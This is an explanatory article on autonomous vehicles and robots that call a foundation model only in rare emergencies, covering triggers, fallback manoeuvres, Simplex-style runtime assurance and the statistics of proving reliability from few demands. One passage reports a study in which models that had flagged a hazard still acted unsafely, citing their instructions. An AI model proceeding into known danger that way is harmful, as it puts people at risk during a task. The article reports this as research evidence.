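# Calling on Foundation Models Only in Emergencies: Testing, Evidence and Risk

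## How a foundation model is held in reserve for emergencies

Emergency-only delegation is a way of building autonomous vehicles and robots so that a foundation model makes a safety-critical decision only when something rare and abnormal happens. The rest of the time, conventional software runs the machine and the model is idle. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks. The ones used here are mostly language models and vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. Many of the published examples are research prototypes, including drones, a small harbour vessel and an underwater vehicle.

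The design appeals to engineers because ordinary control software handles situations nobody planned for badly. But it is hard to check, because a component that acts only in rare emergencies leaves few records of how it acts. Mistakes in an emergency can also have serious consequences.

### A landing pad on fire

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a delivery drone descending to a landing pad strewn with burning debris. The drone's controls can put it down on the pad as accurately as on any other day, but landing there isn't safe.

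The *nominal controller* operates the machine in ordinary conditions. Here it is a planner that keeps recomputing the drone's path to the pad within limits on position, speed and thrust. It does not account for fire, but alongside each new path it computes escape paths to other landing places (a parking lot and an open field, in the simulated version), and it never takes a step that would close off all of them.

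The *trigger* is the monitor or rule that determines when the system calls the foundation model. Here, software turns the camera image into a short description, and a small language model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts descriptions with similar meanings close together. The drone carries a store of embeddings from its uneventful past flights. In the simplest version, the trigger finds the stored embedding most similar to the current one and raises an alarm if the two are too far apart. In their text-based tests, the team set the threshold at the 95th percentile of ordinary observations, so about one ordinary observation in twenty would also raise an alarm. This false alarm rate is tolerable because an alarm does not abort the landing.

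The alarm calls the foundation model, which receives a description of the scene and the list of escapes still available. Its answer amounts to either zero, meaning carry on, or the number of an escape. While the drone waits for the answer, it follows a stretch of path that all the escapes share, which in practice slows it down.

The *fallback manoeuvre* is the action taken in the emergency, in this case a flight to the parking lot or the field. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach whichever place the model picked within a fixed time. The proof assumes that the answer arrives before a deadline, and it has no bearing on whether the answer was a good one. The team itself lists the correctness of the model's choices as a matter for further analysis. (When they flew a real drone, the trouble on the pad was another drone that had parked there. Nobody lit a fire.)

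A *demand* is one occasion on which the machine needs its emergency function, whether or not the trigger detects it. The burning pad is a demand. In one real flight, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the trigger and the model correctly returned "carry on", so the model was called although there was no demand. If the trigger misses a fire, there is a demand but the model is never called, and the nominal controller flies the machine straight down into the fire. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on the *failure probability per demand*, which is the chance of a harmful or inadequate response on an occasion when the machine needs a good one. An estimate based only on calls would leave out the missed fires.

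### Why designers call the model rarely, and why they call it at all

The main reason to call a foundation model rarely is delay. On the drone's hardware, Sinha and colleagues measured 0.028 seconds to compute an embedding and an average of 18.88 seconds to get a reasoned answer from GPT-4 over the network. Their simulated drone averaged about 2.5 metres per second, so it would travel seven centimetres in the first interval and 47 metres in the second. The simulation allowed only 1.5 seconds for the model's answer, and for the real flights the team switched to a weaker model that took about three seconds. Newer models may well be faster, but *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing* (2026) still treats decision delay as part of the safety problem and limits use of the large model even during an emergency. A small image-recognition network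 first rules out clearly unsuitable ground, and the large model assesses only the few difficult candidates that remain.

*Drones that Think on their Feet* (Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes three places to run the model. A model small enough to run on the drone needs no network but reasons less well. The largest models run in the cloud, but the connection may fail during the emergency. A nearby ground station is a compromise between the two.

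One way to avoid the delay is to run the foundation model before an emergency. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) have a vision-language model periodically pick out possible landing spots during normal flight and store their coordinates. When the alarm goes off, a conventional planner can immediately steer the aircraft toward one of them. A rooftop that was empty when the model chose it may have people on it by then, so the planner also checks the surroundings against a list of dangers that a foundation model drew up in advance.

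Constantly querying the model is also expensive, and on an ordinary trip there is very little to ask it. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) built an emergency system for a small harbour vessel. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, they cite both the delay and the expense of constant queries as reasons for putting a cheap, fast detector in front of the model.

Their reason for including the model is that some hazards depend on what an object means. A collision-avoidance system that treats a diver-down flag only as a small object in open water will steer around the flag and over the diver. Keep-out signs and burning boats pose the same problem. Ganai and colleagues give an example in which each object is harmless on its own. A robot can safely pass a person or a ladder, but a person standing on a ladder could easily get hurt. Engineers can write a rule for each case they think of, but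 they cannot think of them all. A foundation model is trained on a large part of the internet, which probably includes diver flags and burning boats in some form. How far that general knowledge applies to a particular boat on a particular day is an empirical question.

### How much the model gets to decide

Systems that hold a model in reserve differ a great deal in how much authority they give it.

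In the mildest arrangement, the model advises a person. In *Agentic Driving Coach* (2026), a small language model receives a car's speed and its distance from a stop sign, and returns one of three codes (nothing, warn or actuate) with a sentence for the driver. The "actuate" code goes beyond advice, since it works like an instructor hitting the brake from the passenger seat. The model also runs when nothing is wrong, returning "nothing", so this isn't an emergency-only system. The example prompt gives the exact distances and speeds for each code, so a few lines of ordinary software could choose the code without a language model.

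A stronger arrangement lets the model choose from a list of approved actions. The burning-pad drone and the harbour vessel both work this way. When the vessel's alarm sounds, software marks up to 15 short straight paths on the camera image, all entirely on water with a margin around them. The vision-language model picks a path by number, or zero to hold position. The vessel also holds position if the answer comes late or in the wrong format. It moves at one knot, and a human operator can take over by joystick at any time.

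The list of approved paths limits the harm a bad answer can do, but it limits some kinds of harm more than others. The software has checked that every path is on water, but not whether there are divers below. The designers brought in the model to catch hazards that this geometric check misses, so a model that misreads the flag can still choose an approved path directly over divers.

Ortiz and colleagues use a looser version, in which the list is made only once the emergency begins. Depth-sensing software finds flat surfaces under the drone, the model ranks up to five of them, and it looks again at close range before the final descent. The prompts require the model to return a valid choice every time, since a drone has to land somewhere, while a boat can often wait for help.

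In the least restricted designs, the model generates the action itself. *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) describes a vehicle that calls a language model at the start of a mission and again when it has confirmed a fault. The model writes a new route, and a mathematical solver tests it against the vehicle's physical limits. If the route fails, the system adds the names of the broken limits to the prompt and the model tries again. The solver can catch only errors that someone has expressed as a constraint.

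Holding a model in reserve is different from letting it run the machine all the time. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) puts "LLM-as-Autopilot" at the top of its scale for drones, where the model flies the entire mission. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) also keeps the model running constantly, but in conversation and therapy, with a separate observer checking what it proposes. Such designs have their own risks, but they produce evidence about the model continuously, while a model in reserve produces almost none.

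### The older design, which trusts the simple part in danger

Engineers developed a way to use components they could not verify long before foundation models existed. The *Simplex architecture*, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. The complex controller does the routine work, and the simple one takes over when danger threatens. This is the opposite of holding a foundation model in reserve, where the complex component is called on only in emergencies.

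Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is fast, but nobody can prove it correct, and the other is slow but proven. The system runs the fast program, which can rearrange items but not add or delete them, and then checks that the result is in order, which is easy. If the result is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is. Sha's aviation example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal flight software should keep the aircraft within the region where a second controller, based on the 747's long-used control laws, could keep it stable.

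*Runtime assurance* is the broader name for systems that monitor a controller and override it when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes one that saved a life in May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, with less than 3,000 feet to spare. That manoeuvre is the only one the system has on the F-16, and its designers verified it in advance.

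The monitor in such a system relies on a calculation, which Hobbs and colleagues illustrate with a car driving towards a wall. If the car is at distance *d* from the wall and moving at speed *v*, in units where the hardest possible braking equals 1, it can still stop in time when *v*² ≤ 2*d*. The monitor computes where each command from the main controller would lead. If the inequality would still hold there, the command goes through; otherwise the backup brakes while there is still room to stop. The burning-pad trigger instead measures how much a scene differs from past experience, so it can react to unusual scenes that are harmless and miss familiar-looking ones that are deadly.

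*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) likens Simplex to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Emergency-only delegation gives the second set of controls to an untested driver. It uses the component engineers understand well for routine operation and the one they understand least for emergencies. Simplex remains the mainstream advice for foundation models too. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) recommends it for such systems, with a verified controller ready to brake, hover or abort whenever the evidence no longer supports trusting the learned one.

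The reversal is less complete than it sounds. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that the backup need not be verified in advance if the system checks the backup's commands as it runs. They prove that such a system is safe even with neural networks that sometimes output unsafe commands. The underwater vehicle's solver works somewhat like this, as do the escape paths that the drone keeps open. But such a check needs a definition of "unsafe" that a computer can evaluate, such as two aircraft being closer than a set distance. A computer can't check whether the pad is on fire unless someone has built a fire detector, and a system with a fire detector has much less need for the foundation model.

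Defenders of emergency-only delegation can also fairly object that a simple, verified fallback may not be safe. A drone that hovers over the burning pad will eventually run out of battery. Christensen and colleagues point out that stopping a vessel is sometimes impossible and sometimes makes matters worse. Simplex is clearly the better design wherever a simple manoeuvre is safe in every emergency, so the case for the model depends on emergencies where no simple manoeuvre is safe.

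### Rare in the world and rare in the data

An *operational design domain* is the set of stated conditions in which an automated system is designed to work, such as certain roads, weather or waters. *Out-of-distribution* means unlike the data on which a system was trained or tested. The two concepts differ, though people often treat them as the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the difference with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car developed for Europe. A rare European sign is inside it, so the car ought to cope, but the model may never have learned the sign if it appears in only a few training images.

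Something can be more or less common in a dataset than it is in the world. Hodge and colleagues mention a vision model that was trained on daytime images and then used at night. Night is not rare, but it is out-of-distribution for that model. Fire at sea is rare, but it makes up 10 of the 40 scenes in the harbour vessel's main test set because Christensen and colleagues wanted enough fires to study. They used an image generator to add flames to photographs taken from the boat.

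That was a sensible way to build a test, but it changes what a score means. To take invented figures, a model that failed on two of the ten fires and on nothing else would score 95%. If one real demand in a thousand is a fire, and the test scenes are a fair guide to the rest, the model will fail about once in 5,000 demands. If the boat works beside a fuel depot and every demand is a fire, the model will fail one time in five. The test score is the same in both harbours, so predicting the failure rate in either one also requires outside data on how often each kind of emergency occurs there.

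## How much operation can reveal about a component that is rarely used

Unlike a test set, records from real operation cannot contain the wrong mix of emergencies, because the emergencies the fleet meets are the ones that count. This makes them attractive as evidence about a model held in reserve, but the model acts so rarely that the records take a long time to build up.

### Counting emergencies without a failure

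Suppose an emergency function has an unknown probability *p* of failing on each demand, and that one demand has no influence on the next. The chance that it gets through one demand safely is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets through *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is only 5%, a function this bad would seldom produce such a long clean run. Anyone who observes the run can reject, at 95% confidence, the idea that the failure probability is *p* or worse. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

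*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

which is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small.

If a fleet drives a million miles a week and each vehicle calls its foundation model once every 100,000 miles, the fleet makes ten calls a week. We assume for now that every call is a real demand.

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free calls needed | Fleet miles | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.9 million | 3 weeks |
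| 1% | 299 | 29.9 million | 30 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 299.5 million | nearly 6 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3 billion | 57 years |

These figures assume that no call fails. If one does, the fleet needs 473 calls instead of 299 to show a failure probability below 1%. A good model can also fail the test by bad luck. A model that fails on 0.5% of calls, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 calls without a failure.

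A fleet ten times larger would collect emergency calls to the model ten times faster, but it would also carry ten times as many passengers while nobody yet knew whether the emergency function worked.

### What the count takes for granted

The example treats every call as a demand, but most calls in the burning-pad drone's log would probably be false alarms, and 299 correct "carry on" answers are no evidence of how the model handles fires. Missed emergencies are a bigger problem because they never produce a call. If the trigger misses one fire in twenty and the drone then lands in the flames, the failure probability per demand is at least 5% for fires, and a clean record over thousands of calls would not reveal it.

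The formula also assumes that calls are independent. Koopman, an engineer with about 30 years in self-driving safety, warns in the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that a power cut could leave many robotaxis needing help at once. If a hundred cars meet dead traffic lights in one evening, the log will contain ten more weeks' worth of calls, but the model will have dealt with only one sort of problem. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated that if an assessor is less than certain of independence, the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs rises at first as clean results come in, then falls, eventually to zero. This happens because conditions can stay easy for long stretches, during which an unreliable function can build up a very long clean run.

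The mix of emergencies also has to stay the same. For example, a clean record in a dry city is weak evidence that the component will perform well in a snowy one.

Finally, the model has to stay the same, which may be the hardest condition to meet. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the general rule that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested. An update therefore resets the count to zero, even if it was meant to fix a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it can make things. The only way they could see to regain confidence was to run the repaired software for a long time.

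If the example fleet updates its model every six months, each version handles about 260 calls. Those calls alone cannot show that a version's failure probability is below about 1.1%, however many years the fleet operates. A new prompt or trigger threshold raises the same problem, since it can change the model's answers or the situations in which the vehicle calls the model.

### The classic limits

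Engineers encountered these limits long before foundation models. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, contains the best-known calculation for cars. It applies the same formula to miles. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

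That is the most favourable case. The cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate of that size to within 20%. To have a good chance of showing that they are 20% safer than human drivers, they would need 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Injuries are more common than deaths, so they require less driving. About two months of driving, or 3.9 million miles, without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

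With one call per 100,000 miles, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would contain 2,750 calls, enough to show a failure probability below about 0.11%. If every failure killed one person, that would mean 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which matches the human rate because the calculation is the same. Rare calls therefore don't make it harder to bound the number of failures *per mile*, because they slow down the evidence but also give the model fewer chances to fail. However, it stays unknown for years how well the model decides once an emergency has begun. That becomes a practical problem if emergencies turn out to be more frequent than expected, because the number of failures per mile then rises in proportion.

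Aviation has much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

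Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that need to respond only occasionally. If engineers can run each test much faster than real inputs arrive, testing takes far less time. Assuming a tenth of a second per test, they calculated that a system receiving ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, while a system receiving one input a month would need 16 days. They expected this to be of little help, partly because slow systems usually do more work on each input, and partly because somebody has to check whether each answer is right.

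An emergency-only model is close to their exception. It could answer 2,995 test emergencies in under 16 hours, even at the 18.88 seconds that GPT-4 took on average to answer the drone. The difficulty is assembling that many realistic emergencies in the right proportions and knowing the correct response to each. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made a similar observation about software in general in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back on their paper after 20 years. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now about the test equipment and the means of judging the answers. Importance sampling, which simulates rare events more often than they occur and then corrects for their higher frequency, reduces the number of runs needed but does not remove this doubt.

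Their original paper also shows simply how little a clean record proves. If an observer knows only that a system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, then under one standard way of representing such ignorance, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). The chance that it will last as long again is therefore one half. By the same reasoning, 300 calls without a failure give only an even chance that the next 300 will also be free of failures. Confidence much higher than that has to come from something other than the clean record.

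### Adding what engineers already know

Evidence is usually available from other sources too, since developers test vehicles before putting them on the road. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with operating records. The assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. But when there are few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and assessors can rarely justify a complete one.

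*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied to driverless cars, the assessor supplies three numbers:

- an engineering goal *ε*, which is the failure rate the designers were aiming for
- the confidence *θ* that the system already meets this goal
- a floor below which the failure rate cannot go, since a tyre can burst however good the software is

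Many different priors fit these numbers. The method uses the one that gives the *least* confidence in the claim after the results are in. For a clean record, this worst case puts probability *θ* on a failure rate of exactly *ε* and the rest on a rate just above the claimed limit *p*. After *n* demands without a failure, the confidence that the true rate is no worse than *p* is

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

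Zhao and colleagues reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem in this way for cars meant to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are that safe needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. One who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

The same formula applies to the example fleet. Suppose the claim is a failure probability below 1% and the goal was 0.1%. An assessor who was 90% confident beforehand that the goal was met needs 83 clean calls, which take about eight weeks. At 50% confidence, the assessor needs 326, slightly more than the 299 given by the simple formula, and at 10% the assessor needs 569, which take over a year. No number of clean calls can support a claim of a failure probability below the goal, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

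A good prior could save the fleet months, but someone has to justify it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that high prior confidence could come from safety subsystems with relatively simple jobs, such as bringing the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional means. Emergency-only delegation gives the safety role to the component that engineers are least able to verify. An assessor could still have some prior confidence about particular failures. For example, the harbour vessel's software checks that every path on the list is on water, so an assessor could be nearly certain that the model will not steer the vessel ashore. Nothing comparable supports 90% confidence that the model will recognise a diver's flag.

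The method can also carry some evidence across an update. Suppose the old version of the car has driven its 69 million miles and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, which would be a bold claim for a retrained foundation model. The new version then needs 19 million miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the new version needs 170 million miles, more than the old version did. This is because the assessor started with a strong belief that the old version met its goal, but has only a weaker belief that the new one is at least as safe.

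A failure can do lasting damage to this kind of argument. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that can fail in two ways, by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They first assumed that the assessor can set a floor only for the two kinds of failure combined. Under that assumption, a single missed danger reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no later record, however long, can restore it. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs allow for the possibility that a good monitor never misses a danger, in which case one miss proves that this monitor is bad. Confidence can recover if the assessor has grounds for setting a separate floor for each kind of failure.

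If the log records that one failure occurred but not its type, the calculation can be far too optimistic. In one example, it requires only about a thousandth as much further failure-free operation as the fuller analysis does. An operator of an emergency model should therefore record needless diversions separately from missed hazards.

### When almost every emergency is new

Fleet operators usually improve a vehicle by driving until something goes wrong, fixing the cause and driving on. Whether this works depends on how many different things can go wrong. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles.

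Suppose surprises occur once every million miles on average. If there are 100 equally common kinds, each will occur about ten times in a billion miles of testing, and with luck the engineers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles, the same amount of testing will reveal about 1% of them. Fixing all of those would raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

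Statisticians call a distribution like this *heavy-tailed*. Each kind of event is very rare, but there are so many kinds that rare events as a group are not. In his later essay, Koopman adds that a surprise can involve only familiar objects. A person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign may be a pedestrian waiting to cross, in which case the car should stop and then go. If the pole isn't fixed to the ground, the person is probably a construction worker, and the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around.

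An emergency-only model handles only rare cases. The formula for failure-free demands still applies. If the calls are a fair sample of future emergencies, 299 calls without a failure limit the *average* failure probability to 1%, even if no two of them were alike. But they reveal much less about any particular kind of emergency. A kind that makes up one call in a thousand has a 74% chance of not appearing among 299 calls, so a model that gets it wrong every time could easily have no recorded failures. A low average is little reassurance if that kind is the one that kills people.

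Supporters of foundation models can reasonably reply that Koopman's arithmetic assumes engineers fix one kind of surprise at a time. A model with broad general knowledge might handle thousands of kinds that nobody showed it on the road, or it might have a single weakness, such as misjudging distances in photographs, that affects thousands of kinds at once. The heavy tail gives no reason to expect either outcome more than the other.

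Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe a related problem, in which most data carry almost no information about the events that matter. Their mathematics concerns training, where a neural network learns through many small adjustments, each based on an average over a batch of examples. Uneventful driving adds noise to this average but contributes almost nothing to safety. They show, under a simplifying assumption, that if a fraction *ρ* of the examples is safety-critical, including the uneventful ones multiplies the variance of the estimated adjustment by at least 1/*ρ*, or a million if one example in a million is critical.

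This differs from the better-known "curse of dimensionality", in which data are sparse because a problem has so many variables. Driving has both problems. Leaving out uninformative examples would help, but engineers first have to identify the useful ones. According to Liu and Feng, crashes alone are not enough, because a network also needs examples of near misses in which the vehicle responded correctly.

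A reserve model avoids part of this problem because the trigger helps separate emergencies from ordinary driving. The record of 299 real emergencies may hold more information about emergency decisions than the other 30 million miles combined. But the emergencies that the trigger misses stay mixed in with ordinary driving. If there is one demand every 100,000 miles and the trigger misses one in ten, engineers have to find one missed demand in every million miles of apparently normal driving, often without a crash to show where it happened.

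### Shadow mode

*Shadow mode* can get more decisions out of the same miles. The model runs on live data, and the system records its decisions without carrying them out. A human driver or an existing fallback stays in charge, so the model's bad decisions harm nobody. Salako and Muhammad list shadow-mode trials among the sources of test data that an assessor can use before deployment.

In shadow mode, engineers can measure how long the model's answers take on real hardware and networks, how often they arrive in an unusable format, and how often the model would divert a vehicle that was in no danger. They can also query the model in situations where the trigger did not fire, which is one way to look for missed demands. After an update, they can run the new version on every stored emergency in an afternoon, instead of waiting years to meet similar ones again. But shadow mode does not make emergencies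 more frequent, so the example fleet would still meet ten a week.

Shadow mode also cannot show what would have happened if the vehicle had followed the model's advice. Suppose a helmsman steers a boat to the left of a diver's flag and nobody is hurt, while the model in shadow mode picked a path to the right. The log records only what happened on the left, so it cannot show whether a swimmer on the right would have got out of the way.

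When the model and the person in charge choose the same action, the outcome is evidence about the model. When they disagree, the recordings alone don't show what the model's choice would have led to, and a few such cases can greatly change the estimate of how often it fails. Suppose the model agrees with the person in 280 of 299 emergencies, all of which end well, and disagrees in the other 19. If its choice would have been safe in all 19, it had no failures and its failure probability is probably below 1%, but if its choice would have been harmful in all 19, it failed more than 6% of the time.

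Emergencies that need several decisions in a row make this worse. When a drone rechecks its chosen landing place before the final descent, what it sees depends on where the first choice took it. In shadow mode someone else makes that first choice, so the model never has to respond to the results of its own mistakes.

Engineers can try to work out what would have happened without an intervention. Kalra and Paddock mention that developers already do this after a safety driver takes over, to determine whether the car would have crashed. Salako and Muhammad explain that this is unavoidable for a monitor that can order a car to brake, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Somebody has to simulate the drive without the braking, including how other road users might have reacted, and the result depends on the simulation's assumptions.

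## The argument that emergency-only use concentrates risk

A model held in reserve has few decisions on record, and those few were made in dangerous situations. This invites the objection that the design concentrates risk, which can mean that it raises the total risk, that it moves the remaining risk into one component, or that it makes the total harder to estimate. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

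### Four sources of harm

A vehicle with a model in reserve can crash in routine driving, before the model has any part to play. It can crash because the trigger missed an emergency, or because the trigger called the model and the model chose badly. It can also crash over nothing, when a false alarm makes it brake hard in front of a lorry. If every crash counts the same, the expected number of crashes per million miles is

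*H* = *r* + *emh* + *e*(1 − *m*)*p* + *fq*

- *r* is the number of crashes in routine driving
- *e* is the number of emergencies, *m* is the fraction that the trigger misses, and *h* is the chance that a missed one ends in a crash
- *p* is the chance of a crash after a correct call
- *f* is the number of false alarms, and *q* is the chance that the response to one causes a crash

The two middle terms add up to the number of emergencies times the failure probability per demand. Engineers divide the effects of conventional monitors in a similar way. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), for example, has separate scores for the safety a monitor adds, the hazard that remains and the availability the monitor takes away.

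Suppose routine driving causes 0.1 crashes per million miles, 10 emergencies arise over the same distance, and the trigger never misses one or raises a false alarm. One vehicle makes a fixed stop in every emergency, which ends in a crash 5% of the time, while another calls a model instead.

| Emergency response | Crashes per emergency | Emergency crashes per million miles | All crashes per million miles |
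|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stop | 5% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Model with a known failure rate | 2% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Model with only 29 failure-free trials behind it | 0 to about 10% | 0 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 1.1 |

In this example, a model that fails 2% of the time halves the total number of crashes. It also makes risk less concentrated in emergencies, which account for 83% of crashes with the stop and 67% with the model. Good routine driving concentrates risk in emergencies. If engineers cut routine crashes from 0.1 to 0.01, the model's share of crashes would rise to 95%, even though everyone would be safer. However, using the model makes emergency risk depend on a neural network that engineers can't analyse completely, instead of a stop that they can.

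The worry about uncertainty is justified for the last row. By the formula for failure-free demands, a model with 29 clean trials could still have a failure rate of up to about 10%, so the vehicle might be six times safer than the one that stops, or nearly twice as dangerous. Showing with 95% confidence that the model beats the stop takes 59 clean trials, or about six weeks of emergencies for the example fleet. But a model that fails 2% of the time has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure, so most attempts to prove its advantage this way would fail even though it is safer than the stop.

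Whether this uncertainty is a reason to reject the model depends on the decision-maker's goal. Suppose an assessor starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 29 clean trials, the assessor's average estimate of the failure rate is 3.2%, which implies 0.42 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.6 for the stop. But the assessor would still put the chance that the model is worse than the stop at 21%. An operator who wants the fewest expected crashes would choose the model, while a regulator who wants assurance that it won't make things worse would wait.

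The comparison is too favorable to the stop in one respect, because it treats the 5% as known. Engineers know exactly how the stop will behave, but estimating how often stopping is the wrong thing to do requires data from emergencies, which are just as rare for the stop as for the model. The stop's advantage is that it never changes, so evidence about it can build up for decades, while evidence about the model has to be collected again after each update.

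Errors in the trigger can affect the crash rate more than the choice between a fixed stop and a model. If the trigger misses one emergency in ten and every missed emergency ends in a crash, either vehicle has 1.0 more crashes per million miles. The vehicle with the fixed stop also brakes hard at every false alarm and can be hit from behind. A thousand false alarms per million miles, each with a one in 5,000 chance of a crash, would add 0.2 crashes per million miles. A model that can output "carry on" could avoid nearly all of these added crashes.

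### Few observations

A model used only in emergencies leaves few records, which is clear from the design without measurement. The best reply to the argument is that engineers can test the model in simulated emergencies, but the value of those tests depends on how realistic they are, which engineers have to measure.

A model that is called less often can also be less reliable on each call. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) contrasts flight-control software, which works constantly and must fail less than about once in a billion hours, with the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. The target for the shutdown software was one failure in 10,000 demands, and the British regulator accepted one in 1,000. A reserve model called ten times per million miles can likewise meet a looser target than one that runs constantly.

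### Calls selected for being unusual

By design, the trigger passes on only the situations that look wrong, so the model gets no routine driving. But a rise in its failure rate per call doesn't by itself mean that danger is rising. Suppose that eight of the ten emergencies are fairly easy and the model fails on 0.5% of them, while the other two are hard and it fails on 8%, for an average of 2%. If engineers then teach the nominal controller to handle the easy ones, the model's failure rate per call rises from 2% to 8%, but total crashes fall from 0.3 to 0.26 per million miles.

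In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated a car driven by a neural network, with a separate monitor that watched for obstacles with a laser sensor and could apply the brakes. They saved the network at successive stages of training and recorded each version's trips up to any crash. They then replayed the crashes with the monitor's brakes switched on for the last two seconds, and measured the share that the monitor prevented. As the network improved, that share could fall, because the remaining dangers were increasingly of kinds the monitor could not handle. In some cases, extra training made the network safer on its own but made the car with its monitor less safe.

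The formula for *H* makes it easy for engineers to estimate separately how often hazards arise and how often the emergency model fails, then multiply the two. The product is right only if *p*, the model's failure rate, comes from the emergencies that the current nominal controller hands over. Improving that controller can change which emergencies reach the model, so the model's test results can go out of date even if the model is unchanged.

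Defenders of the design reply that a situation can be unusual for the vehicle without being unusual for the model. Christensen and colleagues make this case for vision-language models at sea, where the trained object detectors on ordinary vessels recognize only a narrow list of categories. Turning to the model also doesn't sacrifice a guarantee from the conventional controller, since, as Hodge and colleagues point out, nobody can assume that safety guarantees hold outside a system's operational design domain.

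*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that foundation models are still brittle when conditions shift. It lists invented details, poor spatial understanding and poorly calibrated confidence among their faults, and adds that real-world training data rarely contain catastrophic failures. The paper covers robots with foundation models in general, and recommends independent checks around the model instead of leaving the model out.

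Some test results support the critics. *Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini-2.5 Flash chose the exit in only 67% of trials of a hard fire-evacuation question that its predecessor and GPT-5 got right every time. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) found that the best planner among 23 models failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4% of tasks but produced a dangerous one on 28.3%.

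A model's knowledge of a hazard may also transfer to an emergency without leading it to act correctly. *SayDo* (2026) tested models in robot and chat settings and found that in 73% of the episodes where they acted unsafely, they had flagged the hazard beforehand. Where their reasoning was visible, they often cited the instruction they had been given as their reason for going ahead. A model choosing an escape path has no such instruction to obey, so this weakness may matter less in emergency-only use. Whether pretraining transfers has to be measured separately for each kind of emergency.

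### Why the same cases can defeat both components

Selection would matter little if the cases the nominal controller can't handle were no harder than average for the model. Software engineers studied a similar problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make programs reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and running them side by side. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

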